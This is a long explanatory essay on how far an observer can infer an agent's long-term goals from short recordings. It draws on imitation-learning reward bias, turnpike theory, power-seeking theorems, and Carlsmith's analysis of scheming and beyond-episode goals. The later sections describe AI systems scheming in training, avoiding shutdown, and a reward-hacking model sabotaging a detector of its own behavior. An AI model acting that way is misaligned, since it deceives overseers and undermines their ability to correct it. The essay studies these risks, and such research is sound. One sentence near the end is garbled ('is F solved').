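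*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends the argument to endless loops. If the discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for every expert action and zero for all others, an agent earns more by looping forever just before the goal than by reaching it whenever the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.618. Most discount factors used in practice are far higher.

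The bias can also make an imitator look as if it has learned from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues used a discriminator that they never trained, so its output, D, was 0.5 for every action. The imitator received the same positive reward at every step until it fell over, so the reward gave it no information about the expert. On the hopping robot, it still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright was most of the task.

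Suppose an observer runs such a program on the watering robot's recording and marks step 12 as the end of the task. The imitator will tend to continue for as long as it can under the positive formula, as if its goal had no end date, and to finish quickly under the negative one, as if the job had a fixed end. This difference comes from the observer's choice of formula and would appear whatever the robot's goal was.

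Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. If that reward is r_end, the last action is worth its own reward plus γ × r_end/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times r_end. The discriminator can now compare how often the expert and the imitator reach the end, so ending an episode earns more if the expert tends to do it. The program adds an absorbing state only to episodes that terminated, so it still needs a record of which ones did. In tests where a robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly, GAIL with the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, while the repaired program soon learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

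Jena and colleagues objected that a single absorbing state represents every ending the same way. In one of their test environments, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava, so a learned reward for the episode being over may also reward touching the lava. They recommended a reward formula that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), and it did better in their tests where episodes could end in several ways. But their proof that it removes the bias assumes an ideal discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the imitator, the same formula gives mostly negative rewards and encourages the imitator to end the episode early.

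*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to detect the problem. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should carry on, and −1 in the other, so it should stop. Three implementations of GAIL, given the same kind of data, showed opposite biases about when to finish. Two matched the expert when carrying on was right but did worse than random when stopping was right. The third succeeded at stopping but failed at carrying on.

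Researchers still handle the end state in several ways. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends comparing algorithms only on fixed-length tasks, where an agent can't change when the episode ends. *LS-IQ* (2023) learns a value for the absorbing state, and *RAPID* (2025) uses that method to train drones to fly fast among obstacles. For tasks that end on success, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the simpler option of shifting the learned reward until it is always negative.

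That shift is sensible for engineers who know that the robot should finish, but it doesn't help an observer find out whether the robot's task has an end, because making it means assuming that the task ends. Learning the value of the end state is better, but it requires recordings that contain real endings, and the twelve-step recording contains none.

### Inferring a goal while the agent is still acting

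Most inverse reinforcement learning waits for complete runs. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that revises its inference after every observed action, for cases where waiting is costly. One of their examples is working out where a gunman is heading in time to evacuate people. Their program starts from a reward function learned on related tasks, and then does the following at each step:

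1. It improves its policy once, using the current estimate of the reward.
2. It simulates a complete run of this policy from the agent's first state.
3. It simulates another run from the agent's latest state and action, and attaches this to the recorded prefix.
4. It adjusts the reward slightly so that the run containing the recorded prefix earns more relative to the fully simulated one. It also pulls the reward back towards the starting estimate, because a single unfinished run is little data.

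A simpler program would compare the recorded prefix with a simulated run of the same length. Liu and Zhu call this myopic because it treats the latest action as the final one and ignores what that action might lead to. For example, if the watering robot is rewarded only for harvesting, comparing just the first twelve steps leaves out the harvest that explains them.

The simulated ending corrects this mistake but adds no evidence about the future, because the program completes the recording using its current estimate. The program therefore still can't distinguish a robot that waters until the season ends from one that never stops, unless the starting estimate already favors one of them.

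Liu and Zhu prove bounds on *regret*, which is the total loss from the program's successive estimates minus the total loss from the best single estimate in hindsight. The loss is larger when an estimate makes the agent's actual action less likely or is further from the starting estimate. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, regret after T steps grows no faster than log T. For other rewards, they prove the weaker result that *local regret*, which measures whether a small change in the estimate would still improve the fit, grows more slowly than T.

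Both guarantees are weaker than they sound because the loss at step t is weighted by γᵗ, so late steps hardly count. If the undiscounted losses are bounded, total regret is bounded for any program, including one that never learns.

### Can short segments hide the better policy?

Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed collection of recordings, which many methods cut into segments of equal length H. Cutting the recordings tends to make learning more stable. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it can also make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data.

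Their first example, adapted to the watering robot, begins with a choice between two seeds. The plants look the same for the next H steps, after which one bears fruit, worth 1, and the other bears nothing. Every segment starts after the planting and stops before the fruit appears, so the segments are identical for both seeds. No method that uses only these segments can learn which seed to plant, no matter how many segments it has.

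The proof is correct, but it depends on where the segments begin and on what information the states contain. If the segments came from every part of the run and the pot were labeled with the name of the seed, single-step segments would be enough. The learner could work out from the last step which label leads to fruit, carry that value back one step at a time, as bootstrapping does, and see which planting leads to that label. Without the label, including the planting in some segments would let the learner tell the two choices apart, but it couldn't tell which was better unless a segment ran from the planting to the fruit. The information is missing because nothing in the data connects the choice with its result, and short segments alone don't cause that.

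In the second example, the robot can pick a leaf at each of H + 1 steps, for a reward of 1 per leaf. If it picks any, the plant dies at the end, and the penalty is larger than the reward for all the leaves combined. With H = 12 and a penalty of 100, a robot that picks a leaf at every step ends with 13 − 100 = −87, and a robot that leaves the plant alone ends with 0. A learner that adds up only the first 13 rewards ranks the leaf-picker higher, by 13 to 0.

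These two policies are easy to tell apart, since one robot picks leaves and the other doesn't. The learner goes wrong because it treats the end of the segment as the end of the task and values everything afterward at zero. If the state shows whether the robot has picked a leaf, and other segments include the plant's death, a learner that estimates the value of the last state will prefer the patient robot. An observer who made the same mistake, assuming that the patient robot cared only about the first 13 steps, would conclude that it didn't value leaves, when it may value them and be protecting the plant.

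Nidadala and Guthi propose a condition for using short segments safely, called *H-sufficiency*. It requires that any policy whose segments look just like the best policy's also earn as much as the best policy over the full run. The first example violates this condition. The second meets it, because the two robots produce different segments, although Nidadala and Guthi say it doesn't. The second example instead violates a separate condition they list, that totals over short segments must rank policies in the same order as totals over full runs. A learner that adds up rewards only as far as the cut needs both conditions.

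An observer with a million twelve-step recordings of watering robots can't check either condition from the recordings alone. Both refer to what the robots earn over their full runs, and the recordings leave out most of each run.

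## Why early behavior can fit many long-term goals

An observer who handles the end of a recording correctly may still learn little about the goal, because agents with very different goals can have good reasons to act alike at first. They may all need the same resources, they may all do better by waiting, or they may not yet have faced a situation where their goals would lead them to act differently. An agent might also hide its goal on purpose, but early behavior can look the same even when no agent does.

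### Saving now, spending later

Suppose a robot starts with one bag of seed, and any seed it plants grows by 5 percent per step. The robot can trade seed for other things at any time, but only what it buys at step 100 earns a reward. If it keeps all its seed planted until then, it will have about 131 bags. A bag it trades away at step 20 would have grown into about 50 by step 100.

A robot that wants the largest possible greenhouse therefore saves everything until step 100. So does a robot that wants the largest possible pond, or one that wants to burn as much seed as it can. The first 20 steps have the same probability under all three goals, so the Bayes factor between any two is 1. The recording of those steps is evidence against the robot preferring to spend its seed at step 5. But it also fits a robot that simply likes owning seed, which will differ from the others only at step 100, when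 it doesn't spend any.

The match is exact because more seed is always better for these robots, there is only one way to get it, and its growth is certain. A robot that wants a birdbath costing two bags has enough at step 15 and can stop planting. A robot that wants a fountain costing 200 bags can't save enough, so it may gamble its seed early, even at poor odds that a robot valuing every bag equally would refuse. Accumulation itself is very weak evidence of a robot's goal, so an observer who has to judge before step 100 should look at when the robot stops accumulating and what risks it takes.

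### The turnpike

Economists have known a general version of this effect since the 1950s. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name "turnpike" to Paul Samuelson and co-authors, who compared a growing economy to a driver. A driver going far enough takes the turnpike, a fast toll road, even if getting to and from it adds some distance. Drivers with different destinations may therefore spend most of their journeys on the same road.

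Trélat and Zuazua prove this for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the agent can steer the system from any state to any other. Let x₀ be the starting state, x₁ the required final state, T the length of the task and x̄ the cheapest state to stay in. At time t, the distance between the best path and x̄ is at most

C × (‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖) × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

The constants C and ν don't depend on T or on where the path starts or ends. The last factor is small except near the beginning and the end, so the destination matters mainly towards the end.

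A cart on a straight track shows how similar early behavior can be under different goals. The cart starts at the center and must reach a certain point after 100 seconds, while minimizing the total over time of its squared distance from the center plus its squared speed. If that point is 10 meters from the center, the best path puts the cart about 10 × e^(t−100) meters from the center after t seconds, except in the first few seconds, when it is even closer. After 20 seconds, a cart that has to finish 10 meters to the left is only about 10⁻³⁴ meters from one that has to finish 10 meters to the right, and the difference is too small for a camera accurate to a millimeter to detect until about second 90. Up to that point, the recording also fits a cart that never has to leave the center.

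This example has a fixed destination, but Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, also describe versions in which the agent instead receives a payoff that depends on its final state, and versions in which it discounts an endless future. The discounted versions typically require a discount factor close enough to 1. Most of the classical proofs assume some form of concavity, meaning roughly that each additional unit of something is worth less than the one before.

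The best-studied case in finance is an investor who divides money between shares and a bank account and cares only about wealth at some final date. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (Bian and Zheng, 2014) considers investors whose utility for very large fortunes behaves like a power of wealth. If the final date is far away, all investors with the same power start by putting nearly the same fraction of their wealth into shares, however they value smaller fortunes. The usual explanation is that when interest rates are positive, any payoff with an upper limit costs almost nothing today if it arrives late enough. The investor therefore spends nearly all the money on payoffs without an upper limit, so only the utility of great wealth affects the choice. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) concludes that only this power family of utility functions matters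 for long-term investments.

An observer of the early portfolio could therefore estimate how the investor feels about risking a huge fortune, but not what the investor would do with a small one. How early the differences appear depends on the market. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (2025) finds that portfolios become alike faster if the market grows faster and if the investors' utilities are more similar. The effect can fail if the investor also spends money along the way. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds cases in which the share held in risky assets keeps depending on the investor's wealth, however distant the final date. In those cases, an early portfolio carries more information about the investor's preferences.

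### How much of the future affects the first day

Forecasts cost money, so planners have a practical reason to study the same question. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) consider a battery owner who buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Each day the owner plans over a long period but commits only to the next 24 hours. The planning period is a *forecast horizon* if the first day's decisions remain optimal whatever the prices are after the period ends.

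Prat and colleagues prove that two calculations are enough to check whether a period is a forecast horizon. The first finds the best plan that leaves the battery as empty as possible at the end of the period, and the second finds the best plan that leaves it as full as possible. The period is a forecast horizon exactly when some best plan of each kind leaves the same charge in the battery after the first day. If an owner who wants to end with an empty battery and one who wants to end with a full battery can follow the same schedule on the first day, an observer can't tell from a recording of that day which goal the owner has.

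With Danish electricity prices from late 2024, the shortest forecast horizon was often longer than the 48 hours usually used in practice, even for batteries that fill or empty within about half a day. For slower batteries, it was always well over 48 hours. The longest was 410 hours, or about 17 days, so nothing the owner wanted after that could affect how the battery was run on the first day. Prat and colleagues note that this is much shorter than a battery's remaining life. An owner who will scrap the battery in three years therefore runs it just like one who plans to keep it going forever, until the scrapping date is near.

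How far ahead the owner plans can't be inferred from the owner's profits, either. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), profit at first rises with the length of the planning period, then levels off. For problems with discounting and uncertainty, *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) derives a formula for how far ahead a planner must look to keep the loss below a chosen amount.

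But some problems have no forecast horizon, and the first step can reveal a distant aim. In an example adapted from Prat and colleagues, a half-full battery can fill or empty in one step, but charging loses a fifth of the electricity. The price is 100 now and 90 at every later step. An owner who wants to end up empty sells now, because the price will never be this high again. An owner who wants to end up full keeps the charge, because replacing a unit sold for 100 would cost 90/0.8, or 112.50. The two owners act differently at the first step however far away the end is. How much an observer can learn from early behavior therefore depends on the environment as well as the length of the recording.

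### Keeping options open

Seed, money and staying in working order are useful for many purposes. The idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones is called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* how researchers use it to predict the behavior of AI systems whose goals they don't know. But convergence makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, because the same behavior can fit many goals.

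An observer learns less about an agent's goal from behavior that would serve many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes. Pac-Man can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Two make death the best outcome, two the cherry and two the apple. An observer who sees Pac-Man turn right can eliminate the two that favor death, but can't tell which fruit Pac-Man prefers. If there were 999 ways to survive instead of two, turning right would eliminate only one goal in a thousand.

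Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results of this kind. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. For any reward function, they consider every variant made by swapping which states get which rewards. If the options on one side of a fork include a copy of all the options on the other, the first side is optimal for at least as many of these variants as the second. A similar result holds for the final states and loops an agent can reach when it maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Because shutdown is a single final state, avoiding it is then optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as an earlier example of convergence.

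These theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees the whole state, and an optimal policy. They also depend on the agent looking ahead. If γ is 0 and every state draws its reward from the same distribution, both sides of a fork are equally likely to be best, no matter how many options lie beyond them. An agent that consistently makes sacrifices to keep its options open is therefore probably planning ahead, but the observer still doesn't know what goal it is planning for.

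The usual objection is that trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its settings make it choose death, swapping some of them makes it choose survival. Most settings then lead to survival. A procedure that ignores its settings and always turns left doesn't qualify, but one that picks among the three outcomes at random does. Because even random choice qualifies, Pac-Man's survival is weak evidence that it has a goal.

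Counting settings doesn't show which ones occur. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. According to Tarsney, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* concludes that such theorems don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems assume particular kinds of goals or decision problems, and offers a more general version for any agent that maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree. In that version power is still a convergent goal, but an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless one already knows what the agent wants.

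That failure makes behavior harder to predict, but it helps an observer infer the agent's goals. If the seed robot has to choose between land that suits only a greenhouse and land that suits only a pond, and neither gives it more power, its choice reflects what it wants. Tarsney also argues that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. By the same reasoning, an observer who sees an agent pursue such power learns very little about what the agent would do with it.

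### Waiting for a better moment

An agent can also put off acting on a goal for a long time because waiting would let it achieve the goal better. Suppose a robot can press a button once. Pressing at step t is worth 1 − 1/(t + 1), and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing is therefore worth 0.5 at step 1, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so there is no best time to press. A robot that keeps waiting for this reason never presses the button and gets 0, the worst possible result.

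*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a gamble in which a player starts with $2 and can either quit with the winnings or flip a coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by more than two, and tails loses everything. If the factor is three, each flip raises the expected winnings by half, so a player who always compares the expected winnings from one more flip with quitting never quits, and almost certainly ends up with nothing. Someone who sees the player turn down $54 after three heads may think the player doesn't care about money.

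Discounting solves the button problem. With a discount factor γ, the robot gains by waiting from step t to step t + 1 only if (t + 1)² is less than its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It therefore presses the button after a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of that horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Best step to press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 or 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 31 |
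| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 or 100 |

Discounting doesn't stop the robot from waiting forever if the prize grows faster than the discount shrinks it. For example, if pressing at step t is worth 1.02ᵗ and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted value of pressing still rises by about 1 percent per step.

Suppose an observer watches for 20 steps and the robot doesn't press the button. The observer started with even odds between a robot that is indifferent to the button and one that wants to press it, and considered the four discount factors in the table equally likely for the second robot. The 20 steps without a press rule out the first two discount factors. This only doubles the odds that the robot is indifferent, to 2 to 1. If the robot wants to press the button but sees no best time to do it, the lack of a press is no evidence of indifference, however long the observer watches.

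Waiting can even be evidence against indifference. A robot that didn't care about the button would have no reason to avoid it. If such a robot had a one in ten chance of bumping into the button at each step, the chance of 20 steps without a press would be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The recording would then favor a robot that wants to press the button over an indifferent one by about 4 to 1. The observer would learn much more if the robot found out that the button was about to stop working, because a robot that had been waiting for a better moment would press it, while an indifferent robot would have no reason to.

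People also put things off without expecting any improvement. In *Rational procrastination*, Professor Procrastinate has to make an important phone call but values present pleasure more than future pleasure, and so keeps playing a computer game. The call can always wait a few more hours. The professor does care about the call and would probably make it if the game stopped working, whereas a robot waiting for its button to improve would keep waiting even with nothing else to do.

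### The procrastination paradox

Delay can also arise when each agent trusts a later one to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this case, the *procrastination paradox*, in a 2013 note on a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Imagine an endless line of agents, one per step, who all want somebody to press a button and don't mind who. Each agent has a formal theory that includes arithmetic. It leaves the button alone if it can prove in its theory that some later agent will press, and otherwise it presses. Each agent's theory also proves that the next agent's theory is *sound*, meaning that everything the next agent can prove is true. The first agent can then reason as follows:

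1. The second agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it presses, an agent after me has pressed.
3. If it leaves the button alone, it must have a proof that some agent after it will press. Its theory is sound, so some agent will.
4. In both cases, an agent after me presses, so I can leave the button alone.

Every other agent can construct the same proof, so no agent ever presses, and each agent's conclusion is false. The theorem generalizes this. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then every theory in the sequence proves something false about the ordinary natural numbers.

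One reply is that the proof has no base case. Each agent relies on the next, and the chain never reaches an agent that has a reason to press. The paradox disappears if the chain of trust is *well-founded*, meaning it has to stop somewhere. If there are only 100 agents, the last one can't soundly prove that a later agent will press, so it presses. The same happens if the agents pass along a counter that drops by one each time, and whichever agent holds it at zero has to press. But the first 99 agents still leave the button alone. An observer who watches the first 20 steps sees the same thing whether somebody presses at step 100 or nobody ever does.

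Another reply is to restrict what the agents may want. In the geometric picture, traces with later and later presses converge to the trace with no press. With the improving button, the values of these traces approach 1, but the trace with no press has value 0. Requiring value to be a continuous function of the trace rules out this jump. If there are finitely many possible actions at each step, a continuous value function always has a best trace. Discounting bounded rewards makes value continuous, which is why discounting worked for the button.

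However, continuity forces the agent to treat everything after some date as almost irrelevant. An agent whose only goal is to water infinitely often fails completely if it waters a million times and then idles forever, but its trace is extremely close to one that succeeds completely. Continuity therefore excludes the never-ending goals that the observer is trying to detect. A finite chain of agents can still be much longer than any recording, even if no real chain is infinite and the paradox can't occur in practice.

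### Delay under a deadline

A deadline rules out waiting forever, but delay may still be the best policy. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, studies *labor games*, in which a group of agents can complete a task only if they perform an action U times within T steps. Each agent wants the task to succeed but wants to do as little of the work as possible. In the first case the paper considers, an agent that can't see the others' plans tends to put off its work, a pattern called *critical completion*.

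An agent can have reason to delay work on a shared task. Suppose the task takes 10 units of work within 100 steps, and an agent can do one unit per step. If it starts at step 1, it may do work that others would have done anyway. If it waits until step 91, it can still complete the whole task alone, and the others have had 90 steps to contribute. Each unit they do in the meantime lets it wait one step longer. Schiavone and colleagues also find that agents prefer to work in one uninterrupted stretch, and that once some agents have committed themselves, less capable ones don't contribute.

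For the first 90 steps, this agent looks like one that doesn't care whether the task succeeds. The deadline eventually makes the difference easy to see, because an agent that wants the task done will start by step 91 if nobody else has done anything. An observer who doesn't know the deadline or the amount of work can't use this, since an idle agent might still start later. Removing the other agents would show the difference sooner. The agent was waiting because they might do the work, so without them it should begin at once if it has even a slight preference for finishing early.

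### Goals whose occasion has not come

Different goals can also produce the same behavior because the situation in which they would lead to different actions has not occurred. Suppose one watering robot's goal is to keep its plant alive, so it would carry the plant indoors during a frost, while another only follows its watering schedule. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of frost, a twelve-step recording has about a 1.2 percent chance of including one, and an observer would need 2,995 steps for a 95 percent chance. Leaving the plant outside in warm weather is no evidence of indifference to frost, because both robots do it with the same probability. Even a frost would not distinguish the first robot from one whose goal is to harvest the fruit, since that robot also needs a living plant. Those two would act differently only when the fruit is ripe.

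*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this point to reinforcement learning. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which training levels always had a coin at the far end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level produced the same behavior in training, and more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

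Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that enters a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in the training-compatible set. They also assume that its discount factor is high, no reward is negative, and none of the states ahead occurred in training. Suppose shutting down is best under some goal, and there are n states ahead that the agent could visit repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these states gives a new goal under which carrying on is better. Carrying on is therefore better under at least n out of every n + 1 goals. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent of the goals, all of which fit the training behavior.

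The argument needs a further, unstated condition. Exchanging the rewards of unvisited states leaves the training behavior optimal only if the agent had no worthwhile way to reach those states during training. Suppose a robot passes a gate every day and never goes through it. If the gate was open and the robot knew what was on the other side, its behavior is evidence that it preferred what it was doing. If the gate was locked, its behavior is no evidence either way. An observer should therefore distinguish between opportunities the agent passed up and those it never had.

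Preparation that takes time or effort may give the observer a clue before the occasion comes. A robot that checks the thermometer every evening and keeps a path to the door clear is more likely to care about frost than one that does neither. But a clear path has many uses, so the robot might instead be preparing for a delivery of soil or for the day it leaves the greenhouse.

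## AI goals that reach beyond the training episode

Unlike the observer of the watering robot, the people who train an AI system decide which behavior earns a reward and when. Knowing this doesn't settle how far ahead the system's goals reach. If every training task lasted ten minutes, it wouldn't follow that the system cares only about the next ten minutes, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith discusses *scheming*, which means performing well in training as a way to gain power later. An AI that schemes needs a goal that extends past the end of its training episode, so the definition of an episode matters.

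### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers have decided to call an episode and reward at its end. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training directly rewards or punishes an action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the training.

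What developers call an episode often matches the incentivized episode, for example when the environment resets after every game, but it doesn't have to. In Carlsmith's test case, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives earns 10 a day from the second day on, while one that always takes earns 1. Whether training favors giving depends on the algorithm.

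*Policy gradient* methods make an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and simple versions train the agent to take. On a day that began with a gift, taking earns 11 and giving earns 10. On any other day, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. Carlsmith wonders whether giving might still get some credit, since an agent that expected about 5 and received 10 did better than expected. Giving can get credit on a single day, but taking gets more on the same kind of day. As long as today's choice is unrelated to whether yesterday's agent gave, taking earns 1 more on average, and the incentivized episode is one day.

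*Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. In experiments that David Krueger and others published in 2020, it sometimes learned to give, even though its estimates left out rewards on later days. During a long run of giving, almost every gift falls on a day that began with a gift, so the estimate for giving stays close to 10. If the agent took mostly during runs of taking, its estimate for taking is close to 1. Of five agents in one comparison, three learned to take and two gave almost 90 percent of the time. For those two, incentives carried over between days that the developers regarded as separate.

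A second layer of selection can have the same effect. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favors an agent that sacrifices earlier games to improve its last one. Carlsmith expects such outer layers to shape agents much less than the training inside them does. That is plausible because choosing one of 1,000 agents provides only about ten bits of information, while ordinary training can adjust an agent after every game.

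### What the reward can reach

Suppose an AI collects gold coins and its incentivized episode lasts ten minutes. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The AI acts.
2. The training program counts the coins that the AI collects over the next ten minutes.
3. The program computes a *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the AI's parameters would affect its expected score, and changes the parameters in the direction of a higher score.
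4. Coins that turn up in the eleventh minute don't enter the calculation.

One AI might want as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes, and another as many as possible over all time. If both take the same actions during the ten minutes, they earn the same score, so the score neither rewards nor penalizes wanting later coins. Training may still turn one AI into the other by accident, because the two can produce the same actions through different internal processes and so receive different parameter changes.

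The longer goal does lower the AI's score when the two goals conflict. An AI that gives up one coin during a ten-minute episode to gain five tomorrow ends the episode with one coin fewer, and training makes that choice less likely. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing an appeal to the world to solve it within the next century, which would earn a poor score. Training weakens a beyond-episode goal in this way only if the AI gets a chance to trade present reward for later results and takes it. The lost reward must also be large enough to matter, because training tolerates some inefficiency, which Carlsmith calls *slack*.

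A goal that extends past the episode could even earn a higher score within it, for example because it is simpler and leaves the AI more capacity for finding coins. One critic of Carlsmith's term objected that it misdescribes such cases. The definition specifies which events can change the parameters, but not which goals the change produces. Someone who keeps a number x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they are trying to control. Similarly, if an AI that cares about coins in the next ten minutes usually cares about coins in general, rewarding the first interest strengthens the second. The objection is right about what the definition can establish. Developers can work out from their training process how late an event can occur and still affect training, but they need further evidence to know how far ahead the resulting AI's goals extend.

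Human evolution is the usual example of this gap. Natural selection has been running for a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years. This shows that a process can produce goals that span more time than the process itself, but it's weak evidence of how often AI training will do so. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that, unlike evolution, AI training starts with an enormous amount of human writing. AI systems therefore acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. But human writing also contains many plans for later years and generations, so this difference doesn't clearly favor short-term goals.

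### How a longer goal could arise

Carlsmith describes three routes to a beyond-episode goal. They differ partly in when the AI gains *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how its training works.

- An AI that doesn't yet know about other episodes learns to want coins, with no time limit attached. This works as well as wanting coins in the next ten minutes, so training leaves it in place.
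- An AI that does research already understands its training, and its goals keep changing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can.
- An AI has a short-term goal that earns a mediocre score. Training lengthens the goal, because an AI with a long-term goal would have a reason to score well now in order to pursue that goal later.

The last route is the most doubtful. Training changes an AI in small steps, and each step normally has to improve the score. Making an AI's curiosity last an hour longer may give it no new reason to score well, so the process might never start. Carlsmith compares this to taking someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family and looking for a tiny change to their brain that would make them care about the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, though, because people are bad at judging what small steps can achieve when there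 are billions of parameters to change. People once argued in the same way that eyes couldn't have evolved through small steps.

The other two routes need only a goal without a built-in time limit, and many ordinary goals have none. "Solve this problem" is F solved, and an AI that gets five minutes for each problem may still want the solution after time runs out. Every successful training run satisfies both "solve it eventually" and "solve it within five minutes", so the AI can't learn the deadline from successes alone. To teach the deadline, a teacher would have to mark late solutions as failures, and even then the AI might learn only that late solutions earn no reward.

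Carlsmith adds that during training the AI may measure time in units other than minutes, such as steps in a simulation, words in a conversation or clicks from a budget of 100. A simulation can run at any speed, and a user can wait a week before replying. An AI that learned to finish within 100 clicks could therefore have a goal that spans months once it works in the real world. Carlsmith takes this uncertainty about units as a reason to expect more beyond-episode goals, because a goal stays within the episode only if it ends at the right calendar time.

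A goal can be limited to the training episode without mentioning time. For example, an AI might want its answer to be honest but not care about the answer's consequences. Such an AI has nothing to gain from later events.

An AI's goals may also become longer-term when it reflects on them. Early training might produce various habits and impulses that favor coins, which the AI later combines into a single aim of having as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith gives this comparison with humans little weight, because many capable people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose to focus on the near future.

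Developers can work against the first route by offering the AI a choice between coins now and more coins later, and training against the choice to wait. These offers are most informative while the AI knows nothing about its training. Once it understands why it gets them, it may take the earlier coins for strategic reasons, and its choice no longer shows which coins it wants.

### Training for long-term work

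The argument so far does not depend on the length of the episode. Carlsmith considers two ways developers might train an AI for work that takes months or years.

If a training episode lasts a month, training directly rewards attention to consequences throughout that month, but it still puts no direct pressure on the AI to care about anything later. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals is therefore as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the AI gets more practice at predicting and attending to distant consequences, which could help it develop a long-term goal. Carlsmith also suspects that a system used to planning for a month would more readily plan for an indefinite future, but offers no justification for this.

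Longer episodes soon become impractical. A developer who wanted an AI to maximize a company's profit over a year could let it act and reward it a year later, but each round of training would then take a year. The developer could instead keep episodes short and reward actions that look as if they will be profitable in the long run. If a supervisor could predict profits perfectly, these rewards would be the same as those given after a year.

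Developers can try to give an AI a long-term goal, such as making a company profitable, by training it in short episodes where a supervisor rewards plans that seem likely to achieve that goal. The AI might instead learn to please the supervisor. The better the supervisor's judgment, the less advantage this has over pursuing profit, and an AI that aims directly at profit may even score higher because it spends no effort predicting what the supervisor will approve. But real supervisors make mistakes, so several different long-term goals could earn high reward. For example, a supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm people outside the company. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account. Short episodes therefore don't limit how far ahead the AI looks, but they make it harder for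 developers to control which long-term outcome it pursues.

### Reward now or reward for every copy

Some AI systems might care about reward itself. A 2026 analysis distinguishes two kinds of such systems. An *on-episode reward-seeker* wants the reward that will reinforce its current actions. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* also wants reward for a wider "self", such as all copies of the AI that share its parameters.

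An AI might develop the wider version of the goal first. Human writing usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers train some systems to have a stable character. An AI that starts to seek reward after this training may think of itself as the whole set of copies. The evidence for this is weak. In one experiment, researchers deliberately produced an AI that exploited flaws in its reward. When they asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such behavior, it tried to make the program less effective, although nobody would use the program in that episode.

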